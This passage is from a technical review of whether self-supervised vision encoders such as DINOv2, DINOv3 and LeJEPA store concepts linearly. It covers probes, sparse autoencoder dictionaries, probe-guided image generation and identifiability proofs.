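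Depth seems harder to read with a linear layer. In Yang and colleagues' test, a linear layer on DINOv3 predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 76.3% of pixels. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports 96.4% with a system that adds about 34 million parameters to a Base DINOv3 encoder. The 20-point difference overstates how much depth information the encoder stores nonlinearly, because the added parameters can learn about depth themselves and combine information across patches.

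Siméoni and colleagues found that in long training runs, ImageNet accuracy kept rising while segmentation worsened after about 200,000 steps. Dai and colleagues trace part of this to the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. The class token takes a weighted average over the patches, and the image-level loss updates each patch in proportion to its weight. Dai and colleagues found more segmentation errors on patches with low weights, such as the wheels of a bus. DINOv3 counters the decline in segmentation with an additional loss that keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

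### An invented vocabulary

DINO's *K* outputs are usually called prototypes. To score them, a small MLP turns the encoder's vector *h* into a shorter vector *u*(*h*), and the dot product of *u*(*h*) with a learned vector $w_k$ gives the score of prototype *k*. After the softmax, with temperature τ, the probabilities of two prototypes satisfy

$$\log\frac{P(j)}{P(k)} = \frac{u(h)\cdot(w_j - w_k)}{\tau}$$

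This has the same form as the equation for two tokens in a language model. During training, DINOv2 learns 128,000 prototypes for whole images and another 128,000 for patches. Each set is about the size of Llama 3's vocabulary. The patch task is especially close to language modelling because the student predicts a distribution over prototypes for each hidden patch, much as some language models predict missing words.

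DINOv2 is therefore a poor example of a model that shares nothing with token predictors. Its loss, like a language model's, trains it to choose among a large set of categories, which could be one reason for linear concepts if its concepts turn out to be linear. But DINOv2's loss acts linearly on *u*(*h*), not on *h*, so the MLP could be turning a nonlinear code into a linear one.

Prototypes alone don't seem to be enough to make concepts linearly readable. CAPI also predicts which cluster each hidden patch belongs to, yet it had a far wider gap between linear and attentive probes than DINOv2. DINOv2 also trains a single vector to summarise the image and learned from far more carefully selected data, and either could account for the difference. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train DINOv2 on the same images with a squared-error loss in place of the prototypes.

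### Building a dictionary of DINOv2's concepts

A linear probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Researchers can instead inspect the vector's coordinates one at a time, but in DINOv2 individual coordinates are weak detectors. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) scored each coordinate by how well it separated broad ImageNet categories. The best one for primates had an AUROC of 0.82, but none exceeded 0.67 for dogs, even though linear classifiers that use the whole vector are accurate. In a model of the same design trained on labels, the best coordinate for dogs reached 0.76.

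Sparse autoencoders look instead for directions that combine many coordinates. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one on the final layer of a Base DINOv2. The model turns each image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers: 256 for patches, one class token and four registers, which are spare vectors not tied to any patch. The autoencoder approximates each vector *a* as

$$a \approx \sum_{k=1}^{32{,}000} z_k d_k, \qquad z_k \ge 0$$

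where only about eight of the strengths $z_k$ are above zero. The directions $d_k$ form the dictionary. For a patch of rabbit fur, the active ones might correspond to fur, brown and the left side of the image.

Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that computes the strengths, to minimise the squared error of the approximation over 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different features from one training run to the next. To reduce this variation, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real DINOv2 vectors. In practice, they used weighted averages of 128,000 cluster centres. The resulting autoencoder accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

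The motivation is a stronger version of the linear representation hypothesis than the one in Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues' work. It holds that a model has many more concepts than coordinates, that only a few concepts are active at once, and that the concepts' directions are nearly perpendicular. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but many more nearly perpendicular ones. A model's concepts could be linearly readable even if this stronger version were false for that model.

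### What classification, segmentation and depth rely on

The dictionary makes it possible to split up the score of an existing linear probe. If the probe's direction is *w*, then

$$w\cdot a \approx \sum_k z_k\,(w\cdot d_k)$$

so each concept contributes its strength times its alignment with the probe. Fel and colleagues averaged these contributions over images to find out which concepts matter for each task.

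Classification relies on the widest range of concepts. For several animal classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important concepts included a type that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere", which is active on the patches around the animal but not on the animal itself. It disappears when they mask the animal, so it is not a background detector. A patch of grass therefore carries the information that a rabbit is elsewhere in the picture. This means a map of where a concept is active can be misleading, because it suggests that the classifier relies on the grass.

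For segmentation, the 50 most important concepts were all active along the outlines of objects. For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images to remove particular cues, for instance by blurring away shadows, and measured which concepts responded. They found three groups of concepts, sensitive to converging lines, to shadows and shading, and to abrupt changes in texture, though some concepts responded to a mixture of these cues. Hundreds of other concepts were active only on the registers, and those they inspected tracked properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion.

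These descriptions come partly from people looking at the images that activate a concept most strongly. The evidence is firmer for the Elsewhere and depth concepts, because Fel and colleagues also changed the images.

### Findings that don't fit separate, sparse directions

The dictionary started from random values and, during training, moved away from the arrangement that the stronger hypothesis predicts. Its directions became more similar to one another and were concentrated in part of the available space. The directions for the 100 most important concepts for each task were especially similar.

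Some pairs of concepts, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines, pointed in almost opposite directions. Such pairs can still fit a linear representation, because the autoencoder allows only positive strengths and so needs two entries to describe the two ends of one axis. The method may also partly explain why some directions are similar, because each direction has to be an average of real activations, which occupy only part of the space. Fel and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained on squared error will place more directions where the activations vary most.

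Position was a clearer exception to sparsity. Three concepts, for the left, right and bottom of the image, were active across the whole dataset. Linear decoders could recover a patch's exact location up to layer 8. After that, the position information shrank to roughly a two-dimensional plane, as if the model kept only approximate horizontal and vertical coordinates.

Fel and colleagues also examined the patch vectors directly, so the autoencoder can't have caused the pattern they found. Within one image, the vectors lay on a smooth, low-dimensional set whose shape followed the objects, even after the researchers removed position information.

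### Landmarks instead of directions

To explain these findings, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, named after an operation that adds every point of one shape to every point of another. On this view, a representation is a sum of a few mixtures:

$$x = \sum_{i\in S}\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij}=1$$

Each $a_{ij}$ is a landmark, such as a typical rabbit in a group of animals or brown in a group of colours. The set *S* contains the groups that are active for this patch. Since the weights within a group are positive and add up to 1, each mixture stays inside the region enclosed by that group's landmarks. The strength of a concept is then how close the mixture is to the concept's landmark, and it reaches its maximum at the landmark itself.

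Suppose the animal group has three landmarks in a plane, with cat at (0, 0), rabbit at (2, 0) and fox at (0, 2). Mixtures of the three fill the triangle between them. If concepts are directions, "rabbit" could be the direction (1, 0), and the first coordinate would measure how rabbit-like a representation is.

Steering the fox towards "rabbit" by adding 2 along that direction gives (2, 2). Its first coordinate is the same as the rabbit's, so a linear probe would give both the same score. But the point lies outside the triangle and is equally far from the rabbit and the fox. Steering towards the landmark instead means moving along the line from (0, 2) to (2, 0). Halfway, at (1, 1), the representation is half fox and half rabbit. At (2, 0) it is a rabbit, and going further would leave the triangle.

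A linear probe still works perfectly inside the triangle, because half of the first coordinate equals the rabbit weight, which is 0 for the fox, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 for the rabbit. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with high probe scores. It differs from the direction view mainly on steering, where it predicts that the effect will grow, peak and then reverse as more of a vector is added.

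It also implies that activations from one layer may not be enough to determine which concepts produced them. For example, the same square of representations could be one group with four landmarks at its corners, or the sum of a horizontal line from left to right and a vertical line from light to dark.

Fel and colleagues derive the idea from attention, the operation by which patches exchange information. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads, which gives a sum of mixtures. But the vectors being averaged come from the image itself, so the argument doesn't show that all images share fixed landmarks. The proof also doesn't cover the network's nonlinear steps between attention layers.

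The experiments are preliminary, as Fel and colleagues say. In one, 10 landmarks per image reconstructed the patch vectors as well as the sparse autoencoder did. But the landmarks were fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images, and patches from a single image have a lot in common. In another, straight lines between two patch vectors quickly left the region where real vectors lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it. This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits better if different patches use different groups, as the hypothesis allows, but many other curved shapes would produce the same result.

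### How good are the dictionaries?

Fel and colleagues' conclusions about individual concepts depend on how well the autoencoder works, which studies from 2026 suggest is hard to establish. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts an automatic interpretability test used for language models. A captioning model describes each region of an image. A language model then generates a candidate description of a feature from the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate it. Given only this description and captions of other images, a language model predicts the feature's activations on those images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

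Chiaburu and colleagues checked their test in a user study and applied it to DINOv2 and two other encoders. The usual measures of a good dictionary did not correlate with the test's scores or with one another. Accurate reconstruction and nearly perpendicular directions are therefore not reliable signs that people will understand the features.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoder features with concepts that people labelled, such as the colours and patterns of birds. Its main results are for CLIP, which learned from captions. Matching each concept to a group of up to three features worked better than matching it to one. For example, "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies. But even the groups did much worse than a linear probe trained on the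 same embeddings.

They then edited photographs so that only one thing changed, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. For both CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries could do worse on this test. In one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's bird embeddings, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 features, an eighth as many as Fel and colleagues', though it described whole images instead of patches.

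One cause of split concepts is that the usual training loss treats an image's patches as independent. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that the loss is a sum of separate terms for each patch, so shuffling the patches would not change the total. The loss therefore does not encourage the autoencoder to describe a lawn with one grass feature instead of switching between several from patch to patch.

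Their alternative splits each patch's code into a smooth part, which it estimates from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. The loss for the smooth part includes a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} w_{ij}\,\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2$$

where $s_i$ is the smooth code of patch *i* and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. If two neighbouring patches both use feature A with strength 1, the penalty is zero. If one uses A and the other uses B, the squared difference is 1² + 1² = 2.

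Mencattini and colleagues found the best autoencoder feature for each labelled class in frozen DINOv2 activations and compared its F1 score with that of a linear probe. For one common type of autoencoder, the best features reached 57.5% of the probe's score with the standard training loss and 65.4% with the new loss. With the new loss, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately, mainly in fine spatial detail.

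The autoencoder caused part of the shortfall. DINOv2 was the same in both conditions, so the eight-point improvement came entirely from changing the autoencoder. The linear probe also shows that the missing information was available in linear form. But the probe had labels and could combine any number of directions, so the remaining 35-point shortfall could be due to either the autoencoder or the way DINOv2 arranges its concepts. Without using an autoencoder, Fel and colleagues found that patch vectors form smooth sets. A list of separate directions describes such continuous variation across an object poorly, which suggests that the representation is at least partly responsible.

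### Guiding an image generator with linear probes

*Linear Probes Can Guide* (Wang, Morano and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a representation is moved along a probe's direction, which none of the experiments above did. It uses an image generator that works in DINOv3's representation space. The generator starts from random noise, gradually turns it into a set of DINOv3 patch vectors, and passes them to a decoder that produces the image. At each step, the generator predicts the clean vectors. The method applies a linear probe to that prediction and uses the probe's direction to push it towards a requested class or attribute.

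Because it is linear, a probe trained on clean images remains accurate on average however noisy the generator's state is, provided the generator is close to ideal. Early on, the noise is compatible with many different images, and an ideal generator predicts their average. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, with probe scores of 2 and −4. A linear probe applied to the average representation gives −1, the average of the two scores. If the readout converted scores into probabilities, the two outcomes would have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.02, which average 0.45, but the average representation would give 0.27.

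Separate networks that were not used for guidance measured how often the finished images had the correct class and attributes, how well the foreground matched a requested shape, and how often body parts appeared in the requested places (keypoints).

| Method | Class | Attributes | Foreground | Keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.1 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 16.0 |
| Add the probe's direction | 93.6 | 94.5 | 58.8 | 76.9 |
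| Adjust using the generator's response | 90.2 | 92.7 | 76.8 | 90.0 |

For classes and attributes, adding the probe's direction was enough to change the picture correctly. This is good evidence that these probes found directions tied to the image's content, since a direction that merely happened to separate the training examples would have been unlikely to do so. It doesn't show that DINOv3 uses the directions in its own computation, because the edits acted on the generator and decoder.

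The same approach often failed on requests about particular places in the image. In one simple variant, the probe's success score was 72 points higher than the outside judges' on these local requests, compared with 6 points higher on classes and attributes. The vectors had moved far enough to pass the probe, but the image hadn't changed to match. Wang and colleagues call this probe hacking. It resembles the point (2, 2) in the triangle example, which passes the rabbit probe but isn't a rabbit.

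The method in the last row of the table avoids most of this. It shifts the generator's noisy input along the probe's direction, runs the generator again, and uses the resulting change in its prediction as the correction. Other features can then change along with the one the probe measures. The improvement is consistent with the idea that valid representations occupy a limited region, but it doesn't show that the region has the shape Fel and colleagues propose. Under strong guidance, images also scored lower than unguided ones on realism or recognisability, as measured by outside networks.

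Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with generators built on other encoders. With a masked autoencoder, guidance produced the requested class 47.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for DINOv3, but it placed body parts almost as accurately (87.4% against 89.5%). They tuned the guidance strength on DINOv3, which may have put the masked autoencoder at a disadvantage. Even so, the pattern matches the earlier probe results, in which pixel prediction did relatively well on spatial layout and worse on object categories.

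## LeJEPA: when latent prediction must produce a linear representation

DINOv2's high probe scores are an empirical finding that its training objective doesn't guarantee. For language models, several proofs explain why linear structure should appear. A 2026 proof does the same for one kind of JEPA, under assumptions that real images only partly meet.

### Two explanations for language models

Jiang and colleagues treat a text as settling some yes-or-no concepts and leaving others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves sex open, and the next token, "king" or "queen", decides it. Suppose the odds of male to female are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then every context *f* that leaves sex open satisfies

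$$f\cdot\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big) = f\cdot\big(g(\text{man})-g(\text{woman})\big)$$

because both sides equal the logarithm of those odds. The two differences can therefore disagree only in directions that no such context uses, and the step from "queen" to "king" is otherwise the same as the step from "woman" to "man".

Equal odds are a strong assumption, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent that doesn't need it. In a context where "female" is already established, the probability of "king" must be near zero. A softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening the vectors to widen the gap between scores. A gap of 6.9 gives odds of 1,000 to 1, and a gap of 13.8 gives a million to 1. On such problems, gradient descent converges to the one direction that separates the two sets of contexts by the widest margin. Every pair of tokens that differs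 only in sex has to separate the same contexts, so their difference vectors all turn towards that direction. The proof covers a simplified part of next-token prediction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the steps for a given concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In the language model LLaMA-2, matching steps were also aligned, though less closely.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, ask whether two separately trained models end up with the same representation. Suppose both assign identical probabilities to every outcome. For any two outcomes *A* and *B*, the log-odds must then match:

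$$\big(g'(A)-g'(B)\big)\cdot f'(x) = \big(g(A)-g(B)\big)\cdot f(x)$$

If the representation has *M* numbers, *M* sufficiently different pairs of outcomes give *M* such equations, and solving them gives $f'(x) = Af(x)$ for a fixed invertible matrix *A*. A classifier needs at least *M* + 1 categories to supply these pairs, and ImageNet's 1,000 categories meet this minimum for a vector of 768 numbers.

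This argument relies on a softmax over dot products, so it applies to image classifiers and contrastive image models as well as to GPT-2 and BERT. Contrastive image models have to pick out the true patch of an image from a set of distractors. When Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of contrastive encoders on small photographs, the two representations came closer to a linear match with longer training, more data and larger networks. DINO also uses such a softmax, but its targets come from its own teacher, so two training runs need not share the same output probabilities.

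Two models can match each other and still both store a concept nonlinearly. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models with representations of different sizes. It proves that, under suitable conditions, models with the same next-token probabilities either all have a given linear property or all lack it. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Proving that the models have the property requires an assumption about how the data are generated. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), a review of such theories, describes a simple model of labelled data in which an ordinary classifier recovers the true underlying variables up to a linear map. From here on, linear identifiability means recovering the variables behind the data in this way, which is a stronger guarantee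 than matching a second network.

### Why a plain JEPA loss guarantees nothing

A JEPA has no fixed set of outcomes on which two models' predictions could agree. A perfect JEPA also stays perfect under any invertible change of coordinates φ that the networks can express, including nonlinear ones, not just the invertible matrices that Zhang and colleagues describe. If the encoder *f* is replaced with φ∘*f* and the predictor *p* with φ∘*p*∘φ⁻¹, the new predictor undoes φ, makes the old prediction and applies φ again, so the error is still zero.

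Suppose an encoder outputs an object's sideways position *a* and its brightness *b*. At each step the position halves and the brightness stays the same. Let φ(*a*, *b*) = (*a*, *b* + *a*²). An object with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 has the representation (2, 5), and one step later it has (1, 2). A predictor that turns (*u*, *v*) into (*u*/2, *v* − ¾*u*²) predicts the next representation exactly.

Brightness is no longer linearly readable. Dark objects (*b* = 0) at positions −1 and 1 have the representations (−1, 1) and (1, 1). A bright object (*b* = 1) at position 0 has the representation (0, 1), which is halfway between them. A linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so no linear probe can score both dark objects low and the bright one high.

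Zhang and colleagues found that JEPAs trained separately, on different viewpoints of the same scenes, learned representations that were close to linear transformations of one another. Training evidently doesn't arrive at one of these solutions at random. But this similarity isn't evidence that either network stores brightness linearly, because two networks with the same design could share the same distortion.

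### LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) train an encoder with two losses. One pulls together the representations of different views of the same image. The other, called SIGReg, pushes the representations of the whole dataset towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction.

Comparing clouds of points in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the representations onto random directions and tests whether each one-dimensional projection follows the same bell curve. If every projection does, the cloud must be an isotropic Gaussian. A collapsed encoder fails this test, so LeJEPA doesn't need a slowly updated teacher network.

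The Gaussian was originally chosen to help probes. The uncertainty in each weight of a linear probe is inversely proportional to the variance of the representation in that direction. With variances of 1 and 1, the total uncertainty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same sum, it is proportional to 0.53 + 10, or about 10.5. Equal spread is therefore the safest choice when the label to be predicted isn't known in advance. The bell shape comes from a related argument about nearest-neighbour and kernel probes. A Huge LeJEPA encoder reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe, about the same as the 79.3% that Assran and colleagues reported for I-JEPA.

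The two losses rule out different distortions. In the brightness example, adding *a*² skews the second coordinate, so it fails the Gaussian test. A spiral that rotates each point around the centre by 180 degrees for every unit of its distance from the centre passes that test. It changes no point's distance from the centre, so a Gaussian cloud stays Gaussian. But it rotates two views at (1, 0) and (1.5, 0) by 180 and 270 degrees, moving them to (−1, 0) and (0, −1.5). The distance between them grows from 0.5 to 1.8, and the loss that pulls views together penalises this increase.

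### Why only a rotation is left

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that in a certain kind of idealised world, the two losses together exclude everything except rotations and reflections. In such a world, a list of variables *z*, such as position and lighting, determines each image through some unknown process. The encoder turns the image into *h*(*z*), with as many outputs as there are variables. The proof makes three general assumptions:

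- The variables are independent of one another, and each changes independently.
- Both views have the same distribution.
- The second view's variables equal a function of the first view's plus independent noise.

The main theorem also assumes that the variables are Gaussian and that all of them change according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between the two views. The Gaussian constraint gives each output a variance of 1, so its loss is 2 minus twice its correlation between views, as in the earlier example of texture and object class.

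If ρ is 0.9, an output equal to *z* has a correlation of 0.9 and a loss of 0.20. The quadratic output (*z*² − 1)/√2 also has mean 0 and variance 1. For these Gaussian variables, the average of *z*²*z*′² is 1 + 2ρ², so the quadratic output's correlation is (1 + 2ρ² − 1)/2 = ρ², or 0.81, and its loss is 0.38.

| Output | Correlation between views | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | 0.81 | 0.38 |
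| Cubic | 0.729 | 0.54 |

These outputs are the first three Hermite polynomials, a family from which one can build any function of a Gaussian variable with finite variance. A polynomial of degree *d* has correlation ρ^*d*. If $w_d$ is the share of an output's variance that comes from degree *d*, its correlation is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

and it equals ρ only when the output is entirely linear. An output that is 90% linear and 10% quadratic has a correlation of 0.891 and a loss of 0.218. With several variables, a product such as $z_1z_2$ counts as degree 2 and costs as much as a square.

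At the optimum, then, every output is a linear combination of the true variables. The outputs must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which gives the first theorem, *h*(*z*) = *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. *Q* preserves angles, so independent variables keep perpendicular directions, which the arbitrary matrices allowed by a plain JEPA do not guarantee.

The second theorem is a converse. Among worlds that satisfy the three general assumptions, only those with Gaussian variables guarantee a linear optimum when the outputs only have to be uncorrelated with equal variance. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a variable still always rises or always falls as the variable increases. For example, training might stretch the brightness scale unevenly but keep the order from dark to bright. A probe could still classify objects as brighter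 or darker than some threshold, but it would get their exact brightness wrong.

The third theorem covers imperfect training. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, and the outputs' covariances are off by ε in total, then the average squared distance between *h*(*z*) and the nearest *Qz* is at most

$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

The loss of the output that was 10% quadratic exceeds the minimum by 0.018. With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0, *D* is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11, close to the actual error of 0.103. With ρ = 0.99, the same excess gives *D* = 0.91, and the bound is too loose to be informative. When two views are nearly identical, almost any feature matches between them, so a low loss is weak evidence of a linear representation.

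The fourth theorem is that a planner whose costs don't change under rotation will choose the same actions from *h*(*z*) as from the true variables, since a rotation leaves distances unchanged. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given.

These results apply to LeJEPA as Balestriero and LeCun train it on images, without a predictor. With a flexible predictor, LeJEPA's loss, like the plain JEPA loss, could allow a distortion such as the spiral, because the predictor could undo it and the Gaussian test doesn't detect it. In one simulation with eight variables, adding an MLP predictor barely changed linear recovery, which was 0.988 with the predictor and 0.989 without it. But no proof yet covers training with a predictor, and models that predict the effects of a robot's actions need one.

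### From simulated variables to a robot arm

Klindt and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated Gaussian variables, which they scrambled with a nonlinear network. They measured recovery by R², the share of the variables' variance that a linear readout explains. A linear readout of the scrambled data gave an R² of 0.73 to 0.78, while one of the trained representation gave more than 0.999 for every size up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.66, but it rose to 0.999 when they used 1,024 examples in each training step instead of 256. The encoder had the right structure to reverse the scrambling, so the experiment tested the training objective, not whether an ordinary vision network could find the solution.

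The next experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint. A small network with two outputs received images of the arm. In one condition, the joint angles were Gaussian and changed as the theorem assumes. In the other, the image pairs came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets.

On Gaussian samples, R² was 0.67 when ρ was 0.3 and levelled off at 0.95 when ρ was 0.9 or more. On the policy's trajectories, the joint angles linearly explained at most half of the variance in the representation. A linear probe in the opposite direction, predicting the angles from the representation, did better. When the two images were eight frames apart, its R² was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. When they were one frame apart, its R² was 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist. Consecutive frames were almost identical, with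 correlations of at least 0.999 for both joints, so the encoder learned little from matching them.

The trajectories broke several assumptions. The policy kept the wrist near two preferred positions, and the two joints changed at different rates. In 13.6% of the trajectory samples, the shoulder had turned past half a circle, where two different angles produce the same image, so no encoder can distinguish them. Klindt and colleagues also tested both encoders on Gaussian samples, which included poses the trajectory encoder hadn't seen in training. The lower scores therefore can't be attributed to the shape of the distribution alone. In a separate simulation that isolated this factor, recovery peaked when the variables were Gaussian and fell as their distribution became more heavy-tailed or more uniform.

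Nobody knows the true variables behind photographs, so Klindt and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people have annotated ImageNet photographs for 17 factors such as pose and background. They trained Base encoders on ImageNet with LeJEPA, DINO and iBOT, using the same code and schedule, and added DINOv2 and DINOv3 for comparison. The table gives linear-probe accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The average covers the nine factors with more than 1,000 examples.

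| Encoder | Average of nine factors | Object class | Pose | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.677 | 0.865 | 0.605 | 0.594 |
| DINO | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| iBOT | 0.628 | 0.741 | 0.583 | 0.570 |
| DINOv2 | 0.656 | 0.856 | 0.598 | 0.576 |
| DINOv3 | 0.645 | 0.813 | 0.589 | 0.578 |
| Untrained | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.530 | 0.532 |

LeJEPA had the highest average, even though DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on far more images. But the comparison used only 64 dimensions, which is LeJEPA's full output size. The other encoders' vectors had to be reduced from 768 dimensions, which discarded more of their information. MLP probes beat linear ones by only 0.01 to 0.03 for every encoder, so LeJEPA's lead doesn't show that its representation is more linear than the others. Scores for pose and background were barely above chance, so these results fall far short of the near-perfect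 recovery in the simulations.

### Which features survive when space runs out

A photograph has more variables than any encoder has outputs. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder four outputs for eight variables, it kept a four-dimensional part of the variables almost intact and lost the rest, rather than keeping all eight less accurately. The theory doesn't determine which part is kept, because under its assumptions all the variables are equally predictable.

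The obvious guess is that a JEPA keeps the most predictable features. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that it chooses a set of features as a whole. If $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of the features in set *S* at time *t*, an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

among the sets that fit the representation. Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the current values reveal about the next ones.

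Their example is a traffic light that turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist who rides at the next step if the light is green now. The light's current colour doesn't help predict its next colour. The cyclist's current behaviour depends on the previous colour, so it doesn't help predict what the cyclist will do next. Together, though, the current states of the light and the cyclist give one bit of information about their next states, because the light's current colour determines whether the cyclist rides next.

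| Features kept | Information about their own next values |
|---|---|
| Light | 0 bits |
| Cyclist | 0 bits |
| Light and cyclist | 1 bit |
| Two fixed features of the background | 2 bits |

The last row explains why JEPAs often keep dull features. Suppose half of all videos show a tree and, independently, half show a wet road, and neither changes during a video. The current value of each feature then perfectly predicts its later value. If the representation can hold only two yes-or-no features, training favors the tree and the wet road over the light and the cyclist. Levy and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain earlier findings, including a JEPA trained on the video game Pong that encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball.

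Two experiments tested the idea on collages of small photographs, with a SIGReg-trained representation of only three numbers. In the first, a random light influenced which of two photographs would be replaced next. The stronger this influence, the better probes could decode the light's colour, although its next colour remained unpredictable. In the second, two pairs of photographs competed for space in the representation. When one pair's next state became easier to predict from its current one, probes decoded that pair better and the other pair worse, although nothing about the other pair had changed.

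Levy and colleagues also steered the selection indirectly. In a test with a single random seed, rewarding the encoder for reconstructing one photograph strengthened its representation of the partner into which that photograph was often copied. None of these experiments shows how large the effects are in a full-sized JEPA trained on natural video.

If the account holds at that scale, a person's intention could remain in a representation despite being hard to predict, provided it helps predict enough of what the person does next. A brief warning sign that predicts nothing else in the scene would probably be lost. This argument concerns only which information the encoder keeps, not whether it stores that information linearly.

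### Categories such as "threat"

Many concepts that people want to monitor don't look like independent Gaussian variables. A threat, for example, is either present or absent, is usually absent, and depends on other things in the scene. Klindt and colleagues argue that important variables are often sums of many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian. This is plausible for the brightness of a room, but less so for whether someone is holding a knife.

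A Gaussian representation can still contain a yes-or-no concept. If a threat appears in 1% of scenes, those scenes could lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean along some direction, where a linear probe could find them. But every projection of an isotropic Gaussian has a single smooth peak, so no gap would separate threatening scenes from harmless ones, and small errors near the boundary would misclassify some scenes. None of the four theorems implies that training would arrange the threatening scenes this way.

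Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would cover the underlying variables but not every concept that depends on them. Suppose a LeJEPA encoder's representation contains only a rotated copy of an object's position and velocity relative to a camera, with right as positive, as the theorem guarantees. The object is approaching when it is on the right and moving left, or on the left and moving right, so that position and velocity have opposite signs. No linear probe can separate that pattern from the cases where the signs match, so a probe for "approaching" will fail.

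For a linear probe to detect "approaching", the encoder would need to store something like the product of position and velocity, which is less correlated between views than either variable alone. An encoder with spare outputs might store it. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder more outputs than there were variables, the extra outputs stayed empty in one simulation and filled with nonlinear functions of the variables in another. Real encoders have hundreds of outputs, so the probe might work on them, but LeJEPA's theory doesn't predict that it will.

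Dependence between variables is another open problem. For example, cows usually appear on grass, and anger affects both a person's face and their movements. LeJEPA's way of producing views also departs from the theory. Reizinger and colleagues point out that the usual mathematical models of how two views differ don't capture heavy cropping, which matters a lot in practice. A crop can remove the cow, which is very different from adding a little noise to each variable.

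### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Even if each concept has its own direction, and a representation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, a probe can fail when familiar concepts appear together for the first time. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where there are more concepts than dimensions.

In a two-dimensional example, the concept vectors are (1, 0) for knife, (0, 1) for kitchen and (−1, −1) for street, and an image's representation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it shows. The training images show a knife in a kitchen, represented by (1, 1), and a kitchen that opens onto a street, represented by (−1, 0). The line that separates these two points by the widest margin gives a probe for "knife" with the score 2*x* + *y* − 0.5, which is 2.5 for the image with the knife and −2.5 for the one without.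 A knife in the street has the representation (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1), which scores −1.5, so the probe misses the knife.

Another line would have classified all three images correctly, but the training images did not favor it over the line the probe learned. In other cases, no such line exists. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one about 20,000.

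They favour sparse coding, a nonlinear method that takes each input separately and looks for a few concepts whose directions add up to the observed vector. Knife plus street is the only combination of at most two concepts with positive strengths that gives (0, −1). In simulations with up to 500 concepts, a classifier on these sparse codes was about 92% accurate on unseen combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the original vectors. With thousands of concepts, the probe was more accurate, because sparse coding could no longer learn the directions accurately. When given the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate at every number of concepts tested.

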